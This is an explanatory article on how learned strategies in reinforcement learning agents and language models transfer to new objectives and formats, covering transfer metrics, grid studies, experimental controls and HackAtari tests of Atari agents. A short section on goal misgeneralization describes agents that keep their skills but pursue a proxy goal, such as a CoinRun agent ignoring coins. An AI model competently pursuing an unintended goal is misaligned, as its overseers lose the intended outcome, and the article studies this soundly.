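# Transfer of learned strategies to new objectives and task formats, and where it fails

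## What it means for a learned strategy to transfer

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance in another. Psychologists studied the same effect in people long before computer scientists did; *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) cites work by Thorndike and Woodworth from 1901. Transfer is useful because an agent, meaning any system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, learns slowly when it starts from nothing, and experience with a related task can speed up learning. Transfer is positive when training on the earlier task makes the agent better at the later one than it would otherwise have been, and negative when it makes the agent worse.

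Sometimes the later task differs from the earlier one only in its objective. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the example of a player who is trying to take a strategic location and is then ordered to fall back and reinforce another front. The order changes what counts as success but leaves the map, units and rules the same. Learning systems at the time were normally trained on one specific objective, and Goodman et al. expected switching to another to remain a research problem for some time. They thought it would be less of a problem if training had already included the various objectives, or if the system could plan ahead with a model of the game.

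### Tasks, objectives and formats

A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy and write it as a function π from states to actions, or as a probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The agent first trains on a source task and is then tested or trained further on a different task, called the target task. Testing the agent before it has trained on the target task measures zero-shot transfer.

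The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that determines which state follows an action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to what happens. A standard example is the mountain car, a simulated car with a weak engine that must reach the top of a hill. Its state is its position and velocity, and its actions are Forward, Neutral and Backward. It receives a reward of −1 at every time step until it arrives, so a faster ascent earns a higher total reward.

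The objective is whatever counts as success for the agent, usually expressed as a reward. The format is how the task is presented to the agent and how the agent responds, including the wording, layout, observations, permitted actions and tools. Either can change without the other. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists tasks that share all their states and actions but have different ultimate objectives, and single tasks whose current state can be represented in several ways.

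With a new objective in the same world, S, A and T stay fixed and R changes. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated two-legged runner whose reward may depend only on the distance it covers or may also include a penalty for acceleration. Changing the reward values does not always change the objective. *Games in Normal Form* (2008), a textbook chapter on game theory, notes that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding any constant to them, leaves a game essentially unchanged. That holds for a game of one move, but adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best plan in a task with many steps. In the mountain car, where each step earns −1, adding 2 would make each step worth +1, and the best plan would be never to reach the top.

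A task's format can change while its objective stays the same. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of two robot arms, one with three links and one with four. Their states and actions have different numbers of dimensions, but both arms do the same job, and the reward depends on the position of the arm's tip. To reuse a strategy from one format (the source) in another (the target), the agent needs a way to relate the two. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes this as a pair of functions, one mapping target states to source states and the other mapping target actions to source actions. The agent maps its current state to a source state, finds the action the source strategy would take there, and looks for a target action that maps to it.

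Taylor and Stone give an example that is hard to classify. The mountain car keeps its three action labels but faces the other way, so Forward now pushes it left. Formally, this is a change in the world, because S and A are the same and only T has changed. But a driver would see it as the old problem with two controls swapped. Whether a change counts as one of format or of world therefore depends partly on how one describes the task.

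Both changes can occur at once, as when the reversed car also has a new destination. Failures are then hard to interpret, because either change could have caused them.

### How an agent acquires a strategy

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step it observes a state, picks an action according to its current strategy, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It aims to maximise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest value, except when it explores by choosing at random. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the strategy directly to increase the expected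 total. With either method, as Taylor and Stone observe, the learner generally has no access to the reward function, only to the rewards it collects. The old objective affects the agent only through its value estimates or action probabilities, and changing the reward function alters neither until the agent trains again.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a base model, meaning the model before this training, and trains it to reproduce example answers. This training uses no reward, so an objective can enter only through the choice of examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports applying SFT to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players move in turn and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. The experimenters computed the best choices for a purely self-interested player and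 for a morally motivated one, and used those choices as the example answers. Both players had the same game and the same assigned beliefs, so the answers differed only because the objectives did. A model that reproduces these answers has learned what to choose in the examples, but not necessarily the calculation that produced them, which it would need if the payoffs changed.

A language model can also adapt its play without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Its next move depends on the text in its context window, which may include the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) describes GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in prisoner's dilemmas with a known number of rounds. GPT-4 mostly defected, meaning it took advantage of the other player, especially after that player had defected once. Its reactions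 to moves within a game must come from the context, since the weights stay fixed during play. It is less clear whether its general preference for defection came from the payoffs in the context or from training. A single sentence in the context can state a new objective, but that may or may not override tendencies learned in training.

### Dominated strategies

Whether an old strategy still suits a new objective often depends on what the other players do. Game theorists use the term dominance for cases in which it does not. Let u(s, t) be an agent's payoff when it plays strategy s and the others play t. As defined in *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), s strictly dominates s′ if u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for every t. It weakly dominates s′ if u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every t, with a strict inequality for at least one t. A strategy is dominated if a single other strategy dominates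 it.

That alternative may involve chance. In an example from the same textbook, a player has three moves and the opponent has two. The player's moves earn 3 or 0, 1 or 1, and 0 or 4, depending on the opponent's choice. Neither the first move nor the third beats the second in both cases, but a coin toss between them earns 1.5 or 2 on average, so it strictly dominates the second move. A player who only compared individual moves with each other would miss this. Vidal writes in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that a rational agent has no reason to play a strictly dominated strategy, assuming it can find out that a better one exists, but learning agents do not always find out.

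The prisoner's dilemma shows how a change of objective can turn a dominant strategy into a dominated one. With commonly used payoffs, the game looks like this:

| Agent's move | Other player's move | Agent's payoff | Other player's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

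Suppose an agent's score is its own payoff. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so defection strictly dominates. If the score is instead the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperation strictly dominates, because cooperating scores 6 and defecting 5 against a cooperator, while cooperating scores 5 and defecting 2 against a defector. An agent that learned to defect under the first scoring rule and still defects under the second loses 1 point against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so no belief about the other player could justify its choice.

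This reversal does not happen in every prisoner's dilemma. *Games in Normal Form* defines the game by the ordering c > a > d > b, where a is the payoff for mutual cooperation, d for mutual defection, c for defecting against a cooperator and b for cooperating against a defector. Cooperation dominates on the sum only if 2a > b + c and b + c > 2d. The ordering guarantees neither condition, though some definitions of the game include the first. If c = 5, a = 4, d = 3 and b = 0, the sum is 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 5 when the players choose differently. The best reply is then to match the other player's move, so neither move dominates.

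The argument also applies only to a game played once. When the game continues indefinitely, or for an unknown number of rounds, even a player that cares only about its own total can do better by cooperating, because its choice now can affect how the other player responds later.

The same small game can also show a change of format. Some prompts in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* used the letter F for defection and J for cooperation. Replacing the names with letters changes the format but not the payoffs. Adding sum-scoring would change the objective as well.

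### Reasons for failure on the target task

An agent may do badly on a target task because it lacks the skill. A language model that cannot add two payoffs, or misreads the table, will choose badly under sum-scoring whatever its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls it a capability generalization failure when a model is not capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting.

An agent may instead have the skill but keep pursuing the old objective. The defector in the example could work out the sums and still choose the move that maximises its own payoff. This failure is closely related to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in an unfamiliar setting but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a game-playing agent that could still complete new levels but no longer went after the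 coins it was supposed to collect. The intended goal had not changed, but the agent had learned to follow some feature that accompanied reward during training but not later. When the objective really does change, the agent may have learned its original goal exactly as intended, though its behaviour on the target task can look much the same in both cases.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has the skill and the right objective but cannot express them in the new format. The driver of the reversed car, for example, knows which way to go but presses the wrong control. Similarly, a language model may choose to cooperate but write "cooperate" when the scoring program accepts only J or F.

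These failures need different fixes. A format failure may need only a translation between old and new labels. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that an agent that acts incompetently would probably benefit from a better internal model of how the environment responds. It also warns that measures that normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the agent competently pursues the wrong goal, since they can make it better at achieving that goal.

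The score alone is not enough to tell which failure has occurred. An agent whose move registers as defection under sum-scoring gets 5 or 2, whatever the cause. Under the definitions in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a capability may need some tuning before it appears, while a goal shows in behaviour without any. One test is therefore to train the agent a little further. If it starts to play well much sooner than it would if trained from scratch, it probably already had the skill. But brief training could fix an outdated objective and an unfamiliar format equally well, so this test does not separate those two. A better test changes one thing at a time, first using the old scoring in the new format and then the new scoring in the old format. An agent that plays well in the first condition and badly in the second can evidently handle the format, so the problem is the objective or a skill that only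 the new objective requires.

Even then, a defector may be pursuing its own payoff or just repeating a move. To tell which, an experimenter could keep the payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, but give both players 2 whenever their moves differ. Cooperation then strictly dominates for a player who counts only its own payoff, since it earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. An agent that understands these payoffs and still pursues its old objective would switch to cooperation, while one that had learned only the move would keep defecting.

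## How transfer is measured

Experimenters measure transfer by comparing two agents on the target task, one that has trained on the source task and one that has not. Each agent produces a learning curve, a record of its performance as it trains on the target task. Reducing the two curves to a single number is awkward because one agent can be ahead at first and behind later.

### Measures based on learning curves

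One agent has trained on a source task and another starts from scratch. Both then train on the target task for N blocks. Let p(t) be the first agent's performance on the target task after t blocks, and q(t) the second's. Taylor and Stone describe five ways to compare p and q.

The jumpstart is the agent's initial advantage on the target task, p(0) − q(0), measured before it learns anything there.

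Asymptotic performance is the level at which an agent's performance eventually settles. In practice, experimenters compare p(N) with q(N) and have to hope that N is large enough, since it can be hard to tell whether a learner has stopped improving. Two agents may also reach the same level after very different amounts of training.

Total reward is the area under the learning curve, P = p(0) + p(1) + … + p(N) for the first agent and Q, the same sum over q, for the second. The transfer ratio expresses the difference relative to training from scratch:

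r = (P − Q) / Q

The transfer ratio, r, is the area under the learning curve with transfer minus the area without it, divided by the area without it. Areas of 1000 with transfer and 500 without give a ratio of 1.0. Multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves r unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward does not. r can also have the wrong sign when rewards are negative, as in the mountain car task. If source training improves the total from −1000 to −500, r is −0.5. Taylor and Stone hoped that researchers would use the ratio more often, but none of the papers in their survey did.

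Time to threshold is the smallest t at which an agent's performance reaches a chosen level θ. The choice of θ can determine the result. Using a range of levels is fairer, but it produces another curve instead of a single number.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of agents. In the constructed example below, an experimenter tests two agents before training and after each of nine blocks, scoring them from 0 to 100.

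| Blocks of target training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With source training | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| From scratch | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first agent starts well but gets stuck at 60, perhaps because it keeps a habit from the source task that limits it on this one. The measures come out as follows:

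| Measure | With source training | From scratch | Effect of source training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 30 | 0 | 30 points better |
| Final score | 60 | 80 | 20 points worse |
| Area under the curve | 540 | 440 | 100 points better (r = 0.23) |
| Blocks needed to reach 50 | 2 | 5 | 3 blocks faster |
| Blocks needed to reach 70 | Never reaches it | 6 | Worse |

The comparison of areas under the learning curves depends on when the experiment stops. If both agents stay at their final levels, their totals are equal after 15 tests, and the transfer ratio r falls to −0.08 after 20. Adding 100 points to every score would cut the original ratio from 0.23 to 0.07 without changing anything about the agents. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together and warn that none of the five allows a fair comparison between unrelated tasks.

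### Grids of source and target tasks

Testing one pair of tasks cannot show whether the source task is useful in general or only for that target. Many experimenters therefore train agents on each of several tasks and test every agent on all of them. The results form a grid with a row for each source and a column for each target, so the source and target are the same task on the diagonal.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, built a ten-by-ten grid from tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering and closing a window. They filled each cell with a normalised area:

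F = (A − B) / (1 − B)

Here A is the agent's average success rate while it trains on the target task after source training, and B is the same average when it starts from scratch. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the denominator is the largest possible improvement over B. In the constructed example, A is 0.54 and B is 0.44, which gives F = 0.18. The formula is undefined when B is 1, and Wołczyk et al. left out tasks that easy.

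Only a few source-target pairs in the grid showed negative transfer, and those values were close to zero. Average transfer varied more between targets than between sources, and some targets benefited from almost any source. A researcher who tested a single source on one of those targets could have credited that source with a benefit that almost any other would also have given.

The diagonal is a useful check on the procedure because an agent should learn a task faster the second time. Yet some diagonal values in *Continual World* were small, which Wołczyk et al. traced mainly to emptying the replay buffer, the stored experience the agent learns from, between tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a grid of ten tasks from the same collection, Meta-World, in which most values are negative and the diagonal is not especially positive either.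 When even repeating a task brings little benefit, low values elsewhere in the grid may come from the training procedure rather than from how the tasks are related.

Researchers usually compare a trained language model with its base model, because nobody retrains such a model from scratch for each test. They subtract the base model's score from the trained model's score on the same task, both for held-in tasks, which were part of the training, and for held-out tasks, which were not. A held-in gain shows that the model learned something, and the change on held-out tasks measures how far that learning carried over. Without a held-in gain, a flat held-out score can't be used to judge transfer. The same calculation can fill a grid, as in a later case with five environments for language-model agents. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues, 2026) uses errors instead of scores.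 It takes the logarithm of the base model's error divided by the trained model's error, with a small constant added to each, so positive values mean improvement.

### Transfer value

A model may improve only slightly on a target task because little carries over, or because it learned little in the first place. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, propose a measure that separates the two by dividing the gain on the target by the gain on the source. Let S₁(M) and S₂(M) be the expected scores of model M in games 1 and 2, and let M₁ be the same model after a fixed amount of fine-tuning on game 1. The transfer value of game 1 for game 2 is:

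V(1→2) = [S₂(M₁) − S₂(M)] / [S₁(M₁) − S₁(M)]

If training on game 1 raises a model's score by 10 points in that game and 4 points in game 2, the transfer value V(1→2) is 4/10, or 0.4. A game's value for itself is always 1. Hongler and Emil note that V(1→2) generally differs from V(2→1), and that both depend on the model, the fine-tuning method and the amount of training. Doubling all the scores in game 2 doubles V(1→2), and when the gain on game 1 is small, a little noise in it can make V(1→2) very large.

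One experiment used three text games and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, separately on each. In Single Text, the player writes a short text that shares no words with a given story but makes the story easier for a second language model to predict. Multi Texts asks for one text that does this for three stories. In Dex Texts, the text must make one story easier to predict and another harder. Training on Single Text helped with Dex Texts more than training on Dex Texts helped with Single Text. Each game had only one fine-tuning run, so it is unclear how much of this asymmetry would appear in a second set of runs.

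### The Game of Hidden Rules

In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which rules help an agent learn which others, measuring transfer as a ratio to training from scratch. The game has a six-by-six board with nine pieces, each with a colour and a shape, and a bucket at each corner. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed. It may assign each colour to a bucket or require the player to fill the buckets in clockwise order. The player tries to put one piece at a time into a bucket and learns only whether the move is accepted, which earns 0, or rejected, which earns −1.

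The learner was an advantage actor-critic (A2C), a form of RL in which one part of a neural network chooses moves and another estimates future reward. Its input included the current board and its six most recent successful moves, each with the board on which it was made. Mathew et al. built two versions that played the same game and differed only in the format of their inputs and actions. The feature-centric version received eight maps of the board, one for each colour and shape, and had to infer from their overlap that a piece was both red and square. It chose a cell on the board and a bucket, which gave 144 possible actions. The object-centric version received a list of pieces, each with its colour, shape and position, and chose a piece and a bucket, which gave 36.

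The measure was based on M\*, the median number of moves an agent makes before it begins an unbroken run of correct moves, at least ten in the main protocol. The transfer ratio was:

T = M\* after training on the source rule / M\* from scratch

This measure is a ratio of learning times, so a value below 1 means that the source rule helped, and a value above 1 means that it hindered. In Taylor and Stone's ratio of areas, by contrast, higher values mean better transfer. For each pair of simple rules, the researchers trained five agents on the source rule, then trained each agent on the target rule three times.

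With object-centric input, learning one rule made related rules easier to learn. Bucket-order rules helped with other bucket-order rules, and rules that assign colours or shapes to buckets helped with one another even when the assignments differed. Two rules that assign each quarter of the board to a bucket helped each other moderately. Learning a bucket-order rule first often made colour or shape rules harder to learn, and vice versa. Rules that require the player to remove pieces in reading order were partly compatible with bucket-order rules but often clashed with colour and shape rules.

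The feature-centric results were much less regular. Learning one of two shape rules helped agents strongly with the other, and there was moderate mutual benefit among some of the bucket-order rules, but learning a quadrant rule first badly slowed agents on the clockwise rule. In several cases, agents that had learned the clockwise rule took longer to relearn it than new agents took to learn it. Mathew et al. suspect that agents in different runs had picked up different tricks tied to particular squares. In a separate test that supports this, they trained feature-centric agents with pieces on only half the squares, in a checkerboard pattern, and then allowed pieces anywhere. Error rates for most rules rose from around 25–35% to 55–75%.

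Other tests used rules that combine two simpler ones. One rule tells the player to remove pieces in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. Object-centric agents that had learned both parts separately needed about a fifth as many moves as new agents, while feature-centric agents gained little. Another rule combines a colour rule with clockwise order. Object-centric agents that had learned both parts needed about half as many moves as new agents, but those that had learned only the clockwise part needed more than 1.7 times as many. Some object-centric agents that had learned only unrelated rules needed more than 3 times as many moves as new agents, while most feature-centric agents needed 1.2 to 1.8 times as many.

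Mathew et al. conclude that object-centric agents show stronger transfer in both directions. One of their results does not fit this well, because learning the colour rule alone lowered the feature-centric ratio for the second combination to about 0.13. The two versions also have different numbers of possible actions, so the input may not explain the whole difference between them. The researchers call the work exploratory and say that, after hundreds of comparisons, they cannot attach a confidence level to any of their conclusions.

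### Controls

A transfer score depends on what the experimenter compares the agent with. Without a base model or untrained agent for comparison, the experimenter may credit training with something the agent could already do. Measuring the baseline too low causes the same error. *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and found that most reported base-model scores well below those from official or standardised tests. In several cases the trained model did worse than a correctly tested base model.

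Even an accurate baseline can understate what the base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, though on average only 23.5% of its tries succeeded. Some of those successes may have been lucky, but the first test does not show that RL taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

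An agent with source training has usually also had more training overall. If the experimenter ignores this, the source task can appear to save time when it has only moved training from the target task to the source task. If the source training in the constructed example took four blocks, the first agent needed six blocks in total to reach a score of 50, one more than the agent that started from scratch. Most of the methods in Taylor and Stone's survey leave out the time spent on the source task. That is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to reuse an agent that is already trained, but not when they are choosing a source task to teach the target task faster.

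Mathew et al. also count only moves on the target rule, but for the combination of reading order and nearest bucket, the moves spent learning the two parts can be roughly added back. Object-centric agents needed a median of 2,478 moves to learn the combination from scratch, so a ratio of 0.2 means about 500. Learning the two parts from scratch took 689 and 667 moves, which brings the total to about 1,850, still fewer than 2,478. The true saving is probably smaller, because the agents kept training on each part until they had also met stricter criteria.

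Two agents with the same training can still learn different strategies, because their initial weights and exploration are random. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed and repeat the experiment with several seeds. With only one seed, a lucky or unlucky run can be mistaken for positive or negative transfer. Wołczyk et al. typically used 20 seeds and shaded every cell in their grid whose 90% confidence interval included zero. Mathew et al. had fifteen runs for each pair of simple rules, but these came from only five source agents, so they are weaker evidence than fifteen independent runs. Mathew et al. also compared repeated runs on the same rule with each other. With five runs per rule, 20 of 60 comparisons were statistically different, and with fifteen runs, 10 of 60 were.

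Experimenters also need to randomise action labels. If a language model trains on a game in which the best move is always labelled J, it will score well on a new game in which J is again the best move, even if it only learned to answer J. An experimenter could mistake this for transfer of strategic reasoning. If J is the worst move in the new game, the same habit looks like negative transfer. Caiata et al. give the actions random letters and list them in random order, so that a model can't identify the best move by its letter or position.

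A low score on the target task may only mean that the task is hard. Feature-centric agents in the Game of Hidden Rules needed a median of 273 moves to learn one of the quadrant rules from scratch and 32,638 to learn the clockwise rule. If we compared raw move counts, a strategy for the first rule would seem to transfer badly to the second, whatever its actual effect. Dividing by the time needed to learn the target from scratch corrects for this, if an agent can learn it from scratch at all. A simpler safeguard is to choose a target no harder than the source, as in the experiments with simplified Atari games in the next section. If performance falls on an easier task, difficulty cannot be the reason. A target can also be too easy to reveal transfer, because an agent that does well without source training has little room to benefit from it.

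An experimenter who does not check for format failures can mistake a badly formatted answer for a lost skill. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all twelve fine-tuned versions of a model appeared to have become worse at commonsense questions, with a headline loss of 3.0 percentage points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and told the models to answer with only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. On logic questions, however, the letter-only format lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

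Formatting can also make transfer look better than it is. A model that learns in training to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it will improve on any held-out test that uses the same layout. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a report by Xiaomi's language-model team that the first steps of RL mainly taught their model to format answers for the program that extracts them. It also cites an experiment in which part of a gain remained after the researchers controlled the prompt format, so formatting did not explain the whole gain.

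One way to separate better reasoning from better formatting is to score every answer twice. The strict score counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format, while the lenient score counts it wherever it appears. In a long training run in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy started much lower and ended at the same 40.8%, so using it alone would have overstated the improvement in reasoning.

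## Atari agents given an easier version of their own game

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are a standard test for reinforcement learning. Researchers run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that passes the screen image to the agent and the agent's joystick moves to the game. They usually train and test an agent on the same game, so a high score doesn't show what its strategy depends on. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) investigated this in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, using alternative modes that the games' designers had built in. They found that DQN, a neural network that learns by Q-learning, specialised too narrowly in the mode it was trained on, though some of the other modes may also have been harder.

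In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that problem by taking agents that already played a game well and testing them on versions of it meant to be easier, or at least no harder.

### Editing a game while it runs

HackAtari, the software used in the study, changes games by overwriting chosen bytes in the Atari 2600's 128 bytes of working memory during play. A byte may hold the height of a paddle or the colour of a car. Writing the same position back at every step holds an object still, and writing a different colour code repaints it. The rest of the game runs as before, and anyone can repeat the edit exactly. The paper that introduced the software, *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games. In the study, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games.

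Most of these edits don't change the objective. Some change how the world behaves, for example by stopping the traffic, and others change only how it looks. An exception is a variation of River Raid, a game in which the player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets. Shooting a fuel depot normally earns 20 points, but in this variation it subtracts 80. The depots look the same as before, so an agent that can't learn during the test is likely to keep shooting them. One agent's score fell from about 16,200 points to 8,000. If it played as before, each depot it shot would lower its score by 100 points relative to the original game, so the drop corresponds to roughly 80 depots. The true number may be lower, because the game awards an extra jet for every 10,000 points, so a lower score can also mean a shorter game.

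### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down and the computer controls the left-hand one. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are usually at about the same height. The agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. As long as both lead to the same moves and the same reward, training does not favor using the ball over the paddle.

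One HackAtari variation separates the two cues. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent has hit it back. An agent that watches the ball should find this easier, because the opponent starts moving late. But an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle misses, because the paddle stays at one height while the ball goes somewhere else.

Delfosse and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from screen images. Five won the original game by 5 to 20 points but lost the easier one by 13 to 18. The sixth, IMPALA, is an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. It won the original by 9 points and beat the lazy opponent by 6. Agents can therefore learn Pong without depending this heavily on how the opponent moves.

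*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported signs of the shortcut. The experimenters built their own Pong and trained agents against two kinds of opponent. One always tracked the ball, while the other tracked it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. The second opponent was much harder to learn from, and the basic agent never scored above 15 points against it in 10,000 rounds of training. Agents trained against the constant tracker seemed to generalise poorly, and the experimenters suspected that these agents were using its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. They judged such agents unsuitable for playing against people, who track the ball less consistently.

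*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a DQN agent that easily beat the normal opponent but could not return the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent. They had also made importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball. A good player might also watch the opponent in order to aim past it, so the maps alone would not have exposed the problem.

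These tests show that the agents depend on the opponent, but they do not quite prove that the agents infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Training did not include screens with a motionless or missing opponent, so the agents might play badly just because those screens are unfamiliar. An experimenter could check by moving the opponent's paddle up slightly while leaving the ball where it is. If the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, it should move its own paddle up too.

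By the definitions in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the failure in Pong looks more like a lost capability than a wrong goal, since the agent no longer manages to hit the ball. In the platform game CoinRun, by contrast, the agent stopped going after coins but kept its skill.

### Freeway without traffic and Kangaroo without enemies

The player in Freeway guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. In the original game, the six agents that learn from images scored between 27 and 34. When Delfosse and colleagues stopped all the cars, three of the six scored 0 and a fourth scored less than 1. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, fell from 31 to about 8. Only IMPALA improved, from 33 to 35.

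This is probably because the agents had learned to time their steps to moving cars. If an agent responds to a certain picture by waiting, and nothing in the picture moves, it may keep waiting. However, the results depend on where the cars stop. In a second variation with the cars parked in different places, PPO scored 39, and two of the agents that had scored almost nothing reached 34 and 40, while IMPALA dropped to 11. PPO and IMPALA can therefore each cross with some arrangements of parked cars but not with others.

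Results were more uniform in Kangaroo, where the player controls a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to rescue her baby, collecting fruit, punching monkeys and avoiding coconuts. The edited version has no monkeys or coconuts. All six agents scored at least 6,000 points in the original, but none scored more than 81 in the edited version. Monkeys are a source of points as well as a danger, so an agent that had learned mainly to stand and punch them would lose much of its score without them. Such an agent would either have never learned to climb to the baby reliably or have learned to do so only with monkeys and coconuts on the screen.

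Changes that affect only the picture can be just as damaging. In Boxing, making the agent's fighter red cut all six agents' scores from 77 or more to slightly below zero. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, PPO scored 391 in the original version, 413 when all the bricks were red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The PPO agents saw the screen in greyscale, so to them the red paddle and ball just looked lighter or darker than before. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from about 4,200 to 475, while PPO lost little.

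### The comparison with people

To check that the changes made the games easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person practised the original version of one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played two recorded 15-minute sessions, the first on the original and the second on a modified version. Participants received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 that depended on their performance in both recorded sessions. The paper reports 134 participants in the main text but 128 in the appendix, after exclusions from the 160 who finished. Either total means only about eight or nine people per game.

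The agents had much more practice. Most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. The agents then played 30 games of each version with their weights frozen.

Scores in different games are not comparable, so the researchers calculated each player's relative change. Let M be the score on the original version and R the score of an agent that moves at random there, and let M′ and R′ be the same scores on the modified version. The performance change is:

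PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

A value of 0 means no change, 100% means the player's advantage over random play has doubled, and −100% means it has disappeared. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO fell from 18 to −15, so its advantage shrank from 38.6 to 5.6 points, a change of −85%. For agents, M is the interquartile mean, which is the average score excluding the best and worst quarters of the games. For people, M is the average of each person's interquartile mean.

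On this measure, people improved by more than 50% on 11 of the 15 games and by about 30% on two others. They did 5% worse on Bank Heist and 37% worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its advantage on 10 of the 15 games. The table shows the original and modified scores for selected games. The ScoBots in the last column are agents that work from a list of objects.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | ScoBots |
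|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 |
| Kangaroo, no hazards | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 293 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different level | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 |

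The percentages don't show how widely the absolute scores differed. IMPALA lost 75% of its advantage in Breakout and still scored about seven times as much as people did. PPO's score in Pong collapsed to −15, the same as people's score in the original game. The people were beginners with much room to improve, while several of the agents were close to the maximum score.

The formula also gives odd results in some games. People scored slightly below random play in both versions of Boxing, and their 53% improvement comes from a rise of less than 2 points. IMPALA scored below random play in both versions of Bowling, yet Bowling is counted among the ten games where it lost more than half its performance. In Asterix, where the player collects objects, the edit replaces the main character with Obelix, and random play then scores about 2,060 instead of 220. The modified game evidently awards more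 points for similar play. Subtracting the random score does not correct for this, so part of the very large improvement that both people and IMPALA showed in Asterix comes from the change in scoring.

Not all the variations are clearly easier. The Bank Heist edit replaces two banks with police cars, and the Ms. Pac-Man edit moves the player to a different level. These are the two games where people did worse on the modified version, so difficulty may partly explain the agents' failures there. It can't explain their failures on Freeway or Kangaroo, where people's scores rose by far more than the uncertainty in the averages.

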